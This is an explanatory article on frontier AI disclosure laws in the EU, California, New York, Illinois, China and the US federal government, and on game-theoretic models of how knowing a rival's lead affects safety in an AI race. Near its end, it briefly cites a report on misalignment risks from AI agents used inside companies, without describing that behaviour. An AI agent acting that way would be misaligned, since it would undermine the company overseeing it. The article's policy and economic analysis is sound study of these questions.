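# How much and when frontier AI laws make developers disclose capabilities, and what rivals learn from it

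## What frontier AI laws make developers disclose, and why rivals care

Frontier AI laws require companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to disclose information about them to a government agency, the public or both. This can include the existence of a model or the risks the company found in it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws since 2024. China runs an older filing system for AI services, and the US federal government had its own reporting scheme from 2023 to January 2025. Legislators wrote most of these rules with safety in mind, but competitors also read the public reports and can learn from a report on a new model how far ahead its developer is.

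Suppose a company finishes training a model in March that is well ahead of anything its competitors have, and the competitors don't know it exists. Until October, only the company's own engineers use it, to write code and run experiments. Then a few outside testers get access to look for dangerous abilities. In December, the company puts the model on sale.

If the company plans to sell in the European Union, its first duty probably falls before March. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching a set amount of computation, or of learning that it will. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The article sets no date for the list, so rivals might see the entry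 in spring or much later.

By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, does not require the company to announce the training run. While its engineers use the model, the company must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The October tests don't change these duties, and the company doesn't have to publish a report on the model until December. In China, it would file with the internet regulator before offering the model to the public. A US federal proposal of September 2024, published by the Department of Commerce in the Federal Register (2024), would have required the company to tell the department about the training run, in confidence, before it began. Officials in different jurisdictions could therefore learn of the same model a year or more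 apart.

### Training, developing, deploying

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single multiplication is one such operation. Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for capability because a company can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is only rough because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. California counts the compute used in the original training run and whatever the developer adds later, including fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

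A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets a different threshold. California's law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that much. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the day a training run starts, long before outsiders have reason to notice. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with high annual revenue.

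Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company. California's definition excludes access that a company gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so the testers in October did not count. Internal use is a company's use of its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In the example, internal use lasts nine months. This matters commercially because a company that writes software and runs research with a model nobody else has may use it to build the next one, and so extend its lead in capability over its nearest rival without selling anything.

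### Four choices in every disclosure rule

Anyone who drafts a disclosure rule has to decide what triggers the duty to report, when the report is due, how detailed it must be, and who reads it.

Disclosure can be triggered by a quantity, such as the EU's compute threshold, or by an event, such as a plan to train a model, a release or an accident. In the EU, the Commission can also trigger it by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A quantity tends to produce a threshold notice, which discloses only that a developer or model has passed the threshold.

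The timing of a required report determines the disclosure lag, the time between a developer reaching a capability and others learning of it. The 2024 federal proposal would have made this lag negative for officials, because companies would have reported each quarter on their plans for the next six months as well as on the past three. California's public report comes out with the product, when rivals can buy access and test the model themselves, so the report reveals less about the developer's lead.

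Laws also differ in granularity, or how finely a report divides the possible values. A law can require an exact figure, a band (a range in place of the figure) or a yes or no. The federal scheme of 2023 required fine detail, at least for hardware. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. California requires summaries, and lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

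For a rival, the most important choice in a disclosure law may be who receives the report. Competitors learn something from even a vague report on a public website, but they learn nothing from an early, exact report in a confidential agency file unless somebody leaks it. California uses both public and confidential disclosure. The summaries about internal use go to an office that must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a rival cannot obtain them by filing a request.

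California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that greater transparency can advance competition, accountability and public trust, so they did not see what competitors learn as purely harmful. They also protected trade secrets in the law, but did not specify how much competitors should learn.

### Which rules are in force in December 2026

| Regime | Date | Legal status | Recipient |
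|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | Department of Commerce |
| US reporting rule under that order | September 2024 | Proposal only; never final | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, final version March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The public; Department of Financial Services |
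| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent auditors from 2028, among others |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025 | European Commission; public list of models |
| China's filing system | 2022 and 2023 | In force | Cyberspace Administration of China; public lists |

The American federal government began by requiring disclosure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report their training plans, who held their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information on industries that matter to national defence. The reasons given in the Federal Register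 therefore concern the defence industry as much as public safety. Officials wanted to know how many American companies were building such models and whether the armed forces could rely on them.

Some reporting did take place under a mandatory survey, which the department issued on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. The September proposal would have made the survey quarterly. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports in a row with nothing new. But the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes. The department never issued a final rule.

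Its replacement is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Whether a model is covered depends on its cybersecurity ability. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework it finalised in August. A rival that heard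 a model was "covered" would therefore not know what level of ability that implied, unless officials had shared the threshold with it too.

The White House issued another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September, alongside an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the administration's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents.

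The states did the opposite, though California succeeded only after scaling back its plans. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began and required yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes how the successor bill dropped those provisions and focused on deployment. This made the law easier to pass, but it also delayed most public disclosure until the end of a model's development.

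Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The final text closely tracks California's law, with additions on incidents, ownership and penalties, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers will publish transparency reports and send incident reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. A new office inside that department will be able to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the details may change after the law takes effect.

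Illinois's SB 315 restores part of what California had dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

No federal statute overrides these state laws, although the White House has tried several ways to limit them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts up to 29 November. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off certain broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. A White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the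 Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some state laws as void where they conflict with federal regulation. States kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, but the pressure may have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act, which was broader than the laws discussed here, with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled on pending suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

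Congress could override state AI laws, which an executive order cannot do, and a Senate draft would do so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which is nearly everything the three state laws cover. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, proposed a different approach. Federal law would set a minimum, and a state could keep any rule "more protective" than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. That test is hard to apply to disclosure. A law that makes developers publish more, and sooner, seems more protective, but it could be less so if news of a rival's lead pushes other developers to cut their own safety work.

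The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2025 as the start of duties for general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine their providers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change the notification procedure in Article 52.

China's system predates all of these. The Cyberspace Administration of China has required providers of certain algorithms to register them since March 2022, and its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Those rules apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

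In the example, the company's rivals could go from March to December with little or no official information about the model, while regulators in Brussels and Sacramento had relevant reports. Race models, which formally describe how competitors decide how much safety to give up for speed, give conflicting results on whether it is dangerous for developers to know a rival's lead. Does a late report, or one with little detail, withhold the information that matters in a race, and is withholding it good?

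## What race models say about knowing a rival's lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described the first formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The more the teams knew about each other's capability, and even about their own, the more dangerous the race became. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model and found that the race is often safer when everyone knows who is ahead.

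### How the Armstrong model works

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

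Capabilities run from 0 to µ, so µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 10, that point rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, a careless team can overtake any careful one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

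Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this three times, varying only what the teams know.

With no information, teams don't know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team also loses ε/n in expectation from the extra risk in races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1.

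With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. Stronger teams take more precautions but still score higher, so a team wins when all the others fall below x, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Reducing safety by ε raises the chance of winning by ε(n − 1)x^(n−2)/((1 − s′)µ^(n−1)), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Multiplying this by se and setting the result equal to the added risk, ε(x/µ)^(n−1), gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Teams therefore take less risk the more capable they are, and none once x reaches en − e + 1.

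With public information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so it holds back as long as es is no larger than Δ. The leader can therefore raise its safety as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

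### Why a small gap is dangerous

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety when they have no information, so the risk of disaster is zero. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The higher of two randomly drawn capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap between the teams' capabilities, up to a maximum of 1. In a quarter of races the gap is at least 1 and there is no risk. In the other three quarters the risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

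| What two teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk at e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk at e = 1, µ = 10 | Risk at e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 1.3% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 9.7% | 42% |

The effect of knowing a rival's capability depends heavily on the particular pair of teams, which the averages don't show. If the teams in the first example have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, the leader runs a 10% risk when it knows only its own capability, but a 90% risk when both teams know the gap. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, knowing the gap cuts the risk from 40% to zero.

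In that example, public information makes the race safer whenever the runner-up has less than half the leader's capability, which happens in half of all races. Average risk is still higher with public information because safety has a maximum. A lead of 1 already lets the leader take every precaution, so a larger lead doesn't reduce the risk further, while a very small lead still raises it by the full amount. If µ is 1 or less, no lead can exceed 1, and average risk is the same with public and private information. The difference is large when µ is large, as the column for µ = 10 shows. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, but with public information even a strong winner is dangerous if the runner-up is close behind.

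Armstrong and colleagues report an exception of their own, at low enmity and low µ. In the table's last column, for example, halving enmity (e) doubles the safety a leader can maintain at any given gap, because the runner-up has less reason to overtake, but it raises safety much less for a team that can't see its rival. They advise teams to share what they know when enmity and µ are low and keep it secret otherwise, though they concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

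Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also thought the no-information case fairly realistic in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Developers can now test their own models, so a disclosure law can't return them to that case. It can only move them from private information towards public information. When the paper was published in *AI and Society* (2016), they added a condition to the abstract, saying the findings would be a guide to safer development if they held up in more realistic models.

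### Adding luck

In the Armstrong model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win, which is rarely true in research. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the teams with two states and let the weaker performer sometimes win, but keep the rest of the set-up. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms.

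The parameter m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small performance advantage determines who wins. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A competitor with an advantage of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

When two evenly matched states have full enmity, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by about mε/4. Winning is worth s, the state's level of safety, so the cut adds about smε/4 to its expected payoff. The added risk subtracts ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. The two effects balance at s = 2/m. If m is 2 or less, both states take every precaution even though they know they are level. At m = 4 the risk is 50%, and at m = 20 it is 90%.

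Learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they discover they are close. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, this added risk between close rivals fades quickly, because cutting precautions does less to help a state that knows it is level with its rival. Risk falls more slowly when states can't see each other's capabilities. A weak state in that position already regards the race as a gamble, so a little more luck barely changes its odds, and it keeps taking risks to make up for a disadvantage it may not have.

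With µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two lines cross at m = 6, so public information is safer below that value and private information is safer above it. Openness may add little risk even when decisiveness has no limit. Armstrong's formulas for that case, at the same µ and enmity, put the risk at 49% whether information is public or private. So the information hazard (harm from knowing something true) is real in this family of models, but its size depends on µ and enmity as well as on m.

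Having no information is never worse than having only private information, as in the original model. Higher decisiveness also makes races more dangerous under nearly all the values the three researchers tried.

They concede that m is hard to measure, and suggest judging it by how confident the competitors are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work quite well. They spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. This history is consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence for the effect of decisiveness in particular, because the United States had also entered the war by then and enmity had risen. If the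 pattern does hold for AI, a disclosure rule that eases the race early on could intensify it near the end.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both models so far, only the winner's precautions matter. This assumption fits a race that ends with one invention, but it fits frontier AI less well because several companies train and release powerful AI systems, and any of these companies could have an accident.

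Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner contribute a share γ of overall safety, between half and all of it, and the loser the rest. Whatever the states know, risk rises with the loser's share, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. With no information and full enmity, safety is proportional to γ (below the ceiling), so sharing responsibility equally gives half as much safety as leaving it all to the winner.

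The case for publicity is also weaker because, when states learn that they are far apart, mainly the leader becomes more careful. In very decisive races with enmity at 0.9, the laggard's safety under the formula never exceeds 0.1, however far behind it is. Such a reckless laggard does no harm in a model where losers build nothing, but it would if its tests were dangerous too. Human players seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

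The historical cases in the 2023 paper support credible disclosure better than disclosure in general. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America built up quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Accurate figures might have prevented some of that buildup. But Sputnik was an undeniable public demonstration to a close rival, and it set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast it with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no comparable response. They picked these illustrations to fit the model, and "risk" means something different in each, from a bigger arsenal to a rushed rocket programme.

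### Newer models

Recent static models mostly don't compare kinds of information, but several bear on decisiveness and on close rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), every competitor ends up choosing the same level of restraint, and the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Consider a case with two competitors, where the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe and risk rises linearly as restraint loosens. The formula then gives a 7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when Polborn's measure of decisiveness is 3, and 42% when it is 30. If the contest is decisive enough, every competitor abandons restraint, even when the prize is small.

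Polborn finds that two competitors are more dangerous than five, because with more competitors a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that more competitors are more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. An account from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

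According to the same account, a firm can slow its competitors by convincingly committing to a slower, safer path. Competitors have to be able to see that commitment, which gives disclosure a use that neither Armstrong's model nor its successor includes. A public report could reveal how careful a developer is as well as how capable.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses leads more directly. It models two states that know the gap between them and choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every economically relevant field. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The contest is again logistic, with an uncertainty term σ that works as the inverse of decisiveness.

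The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. In an even, winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable under the formulas only if each state thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Doubling σ lowers that ratio to about 0.8. The further a state falls behind, the harder it also becomes to keep in a mutual pause, because cutting corners raises a small chance of winning by a larger factor than a large one.

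Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap itself to future work, but they conjecture that it would make a pause easier to sustain, as Armstrong's results also imply. The 2023 model suggests that this would be true only in fairly decisive races.

### Between full knowledge and none

Real disclosure rules almost never produce public information in the sense these models use. A rival that reads the EU's list or a redacted Californian report will have a better estimate of the gap but still won't know its exact size. Armstrong and colleagues mention such imprecise information only as a possible refinement to their model.

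Economists who study contests have found that the effect of a vague report need not fall between those of full disclosure and silence. *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) models a contest whose organiser can decide how much one contestant learns about how highly the other values the prize. If only two values are possible, the organiser need only consider full disclosure and none, but with more than two, a partial signal may be best.

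Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, finds that the policy that draws the most effort from two contestants is to reveal their types when both are strong and conceal them otherwise. The contestants make no choice about safety, so the result applies to AI races only by analogy. But if effort in an AI race means speed, the policy that maximises effort could be a bad one for a safety regulator. A public list of models above a compute threshold comes close to this policy when two rivals both appear on it, though the list would also reveal when only one had qualified.

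Learning that a rival is ahead is also different from learning how it got there. In both race models, what competitors learn about each other doesn't change their capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what happens if they share the research itself. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much compute they put into research would extend this to 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Frontier AI laws let companies keep their research findings, so disclosure can reveal a lead without removing it.

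Competitors in the two information models also can't spy, bluff or check a rival's claims; they receive true information or none. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure, espionage and decisiveness that changes during a race for later work. Omitting false claims and their detection is a large gap for assessing a disclosure law. A company may overstate its progress to discourage a rival, or understate it to avoid alarming one, and the law's effect depends heavily on whether a regulator would notice.

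Both models also leave out time. Competitors receive any information, choose their precautions once, and the race ends. The timing of news therefore has no effect, and no competitor can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment.

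## How late information changes a race

Two economic models from 2026 let firms respond over time to what they learn about each other. In both, learning this late usually makes restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop at the same speed until each one stops for good. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down, pause and restart.

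Heads of AI companies have described the underlying problem. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### Stopping before the rival knows

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each of whose profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk disappears once both firms stop developing, even if they keep selling what they have.

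If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. Beyond that level, the extra profit would no longer cover the extra risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this, make the same calculation and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped. The average delay is 1/ω, where ω is the rate at which news arrives. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and it still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster happens. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, so slow news doesn't make this outcome inevitable.

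In the paper's numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes very long to reach the rival. If the unit of time is a year, the delay must average more than 15 years, while racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Two firms that race on can expect profits worth about 1.2 years of their current earnings, while two that stop together can expect 10 years' worth. With an average delay of 15 years, the rival has only about a 6% chance of hearing of the stop before the disaster, but a joint stop is worth so much that a firm is still on the verge of stopping first.

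The formula behind this threshold is ω = rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, λ is the risk, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Less patient firms need faster news, so raising the discount rate from 10% to 50% a year cuts the longest tolerable delay from 15 years to three. A disclosure lag of a few months is far shorter than either.

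Some conflict remains even with faster news. Each firm would prefer the other to stop first, because whoever stops second ends up slightly ahead. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When news is fast, this overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### When faster news backfires

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. This type could represent a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger.

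If two rival firms are willing to stop, one can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped helps the firm that goes first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it undermines the common date, because a firm can carry on past it, check that its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself.

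The faster news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped. In the numerical example, if the rival does stop, a firm that waits gets 44% of the payoff from stopping together when news takes 3.3 years on average, and 69% when it takes one year. Waiting also protects the firm from having stopped alone if its rival never stops. Since both firms can reason this way, the plan to stop on a common date fails.

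Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can gain by stopping first, and there is an upper limit on how often two firms willing to stop will race forever. That limit falls as news gets faster, but it is still 30% when news is instant.

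Faster news does this damage only within a narrow range of trust. In the example, each firm must think there is about a 7% to 12% chance that its rival would ever stop. Below about 5%, no speed of news is enough, and above 12%, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the common date collapses. The result is a warning about partial transparency between firms that barely trust each other, but only a weak argument against prompt disclosure in general.

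The kind of news also matters. In this model, a signal proves that the rival has stopped. Frontier AI laws mostly require reports on models that companies are building or releasing, so a rival would have to infer a stop from the absence of new reports, which could equally mean that the work is hidden. The 2024 US proposal would have come closer to providing such a signal by making companies keep reporting when they had nothing new, but rivals wouldn't have seen those reports.

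### A lead built out of sight

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g that is slower than full speed. Neither firm faces any risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both face a chance of disaster that can grow as the gap widens. Firms "pace" when they develop at speed g, keeping level with safety, and "race" when they develop at speed 1.

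A firm can lose by slowing down alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. If the rival had matched the slowdown after catching up, the leader would have gained by slowing.

Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if it sees the other speed up. How well the threat works depends on how soon a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that rivals see a firm's internal capability only after a lag L, when the firm deploys it.

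During a lag of length L, a firm that secretly races moves at speed 1 while its rival moves at speed g, so the firm has a lead of L(1 − g) by the time the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but only at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, for example, the secret racer does six months of full-speed development while a pacing rival does the equivalent of three, so the racer keeps a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If safety advanced faster, at g = 0.8, the same lag would give a lead of only about five weeks, because pacing firms would be developing at 80% of full speed.

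The paper's Proposition 4 gives the conditions under which firms can keep pacing despite this temptation. It uses an "effective" risk, the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. As before, α measures how a firm's own progress affects its profit, and β measures the effect of its rival's progress.

- If effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms do better racing together than pacing together, so pacing fails however short the lag.
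- If effective risk is at least that high, and risk never reaches (1 − g)α at any distance above the threshold, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than a cutoff, L*. At the cutoff, racing in secret and then in the open pays exactly as much as pacing.
- If effective risk is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last with any lag. Racing is dangerous enough that a firm would keep pacing beside a pacing rival even if that rival would never retaliate.

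To see what these conditions imply, suppose that g is 0.5 and that a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7. A year of full-speed development by its rival cuts that profit by 39%, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.6 a year. If the risk is the same at every distance above the safety threshold, the formulas give these cutoffs:

| Yearly chance of disaster above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
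|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 30% | 17 months |
| 40% | Any lag |

With these numbers, cutting the lag from six months to four would make pacing possible at a yearly risk of 25%, but would make no difference at 20% or 30%. Faster disclosure therefore matters most when the risk is high enough for firms to prefer joint restraint, but too low for each to hold back without a threat. Even then, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at any lag, so they could have prompt information and still fail to cooperate.

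Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", such as the AI evaluation group METR, which would track research inside the company. This would shorten or remove the rival's lag, but only if the rival learned what the evaluator found. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board or to a government agency leaves the lag unchanged, as do California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. For the threat to work, the rival needs to learn only whether the company has kept to the agreed pace, not the technical details.

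### Models that are useful before release

The lag formula assumes that hidden capability brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. This simplifies the mathematics, because the benefits and dangers of a secret race then arrive together. But the assumption fits AI companies poorly, because they use new models internally before releasing them.

If a hidden model speeds up research, the company can exceed the top speed that the formula assumes. If internal use made the company 50% faster, then with g = 0.5 and a six-month lag, its lead would equal six months of ordinary full-speed development instead of three. The lead could also keep growing after the rival noticed, if the rival had no comparable model. Secret racing would then be more tempting than Proposition 4 implies, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter.

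Risk from internal use, by contrast, would weaken that temptation, because a secret racer would face the added danger immediately but earn nothing from customers until deployment. Fudenberg and Koh leave this risk out of their model, although *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a METR report from May 2026 on misalignment risks from AI agents inside companies. Whether a more realistic version would favour pacing depends on which effect is larger.

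Early risk would also make pacing less safe. A pacing firm aims for each model to just meet the safety threshold on the day it is deployed. Because safety keeps advancing during the lag, the firm's internal models are ahead of today's threshold by gL, or another three months of full-speed development in the six-month example. In the race model, this gap is harmless. But if internal use can cause a disaster, even two firms that keep exactly to the agreed pace are taking a risk, and a longer lag increases it.

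### Why the earlier models point the other way

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the danger comes from discovering that a rival is close behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing firms are safe even though they know they are exactly level.

The difference is mainly in what a firm can do with the information. In the static models, a firm can't reward a rival for being careful or punish it for being reckless, so knowing the gap only helps it judge how much risk it needs to take to win. When firms can respond to each other, a firm can also use the information to see how its rival is behaving. It can hold back because it knows it will see any betrayal in time to react, and that its rival knows this too.

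In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning after either of them slows down, rather than competing for a single prize, so each has something to lose from a race. If one company expected to take the whole market by arriving first, the threat of a later race would matter little to it.

A public report on a new model could have both effects, since it reveals how close a rival is and whether that rival has been holding back. If companies are already racing and nobody expects restraint, the report has no cooperation to protect, and the static models are probably the better guide. The argument for fast disclosure is stronger where companies have agreed to slow down, or are close to agreeing.

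### When to announce progress

Economists had already studied the timing of progress reports, mostly for organisers who want contestants to work harder. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who must pass a milestone that may be impossible and then complete a second stage. News that one has passed the milestone encourages the other by showing that the goal is feasible, but also discourages it by showing that it is behind.

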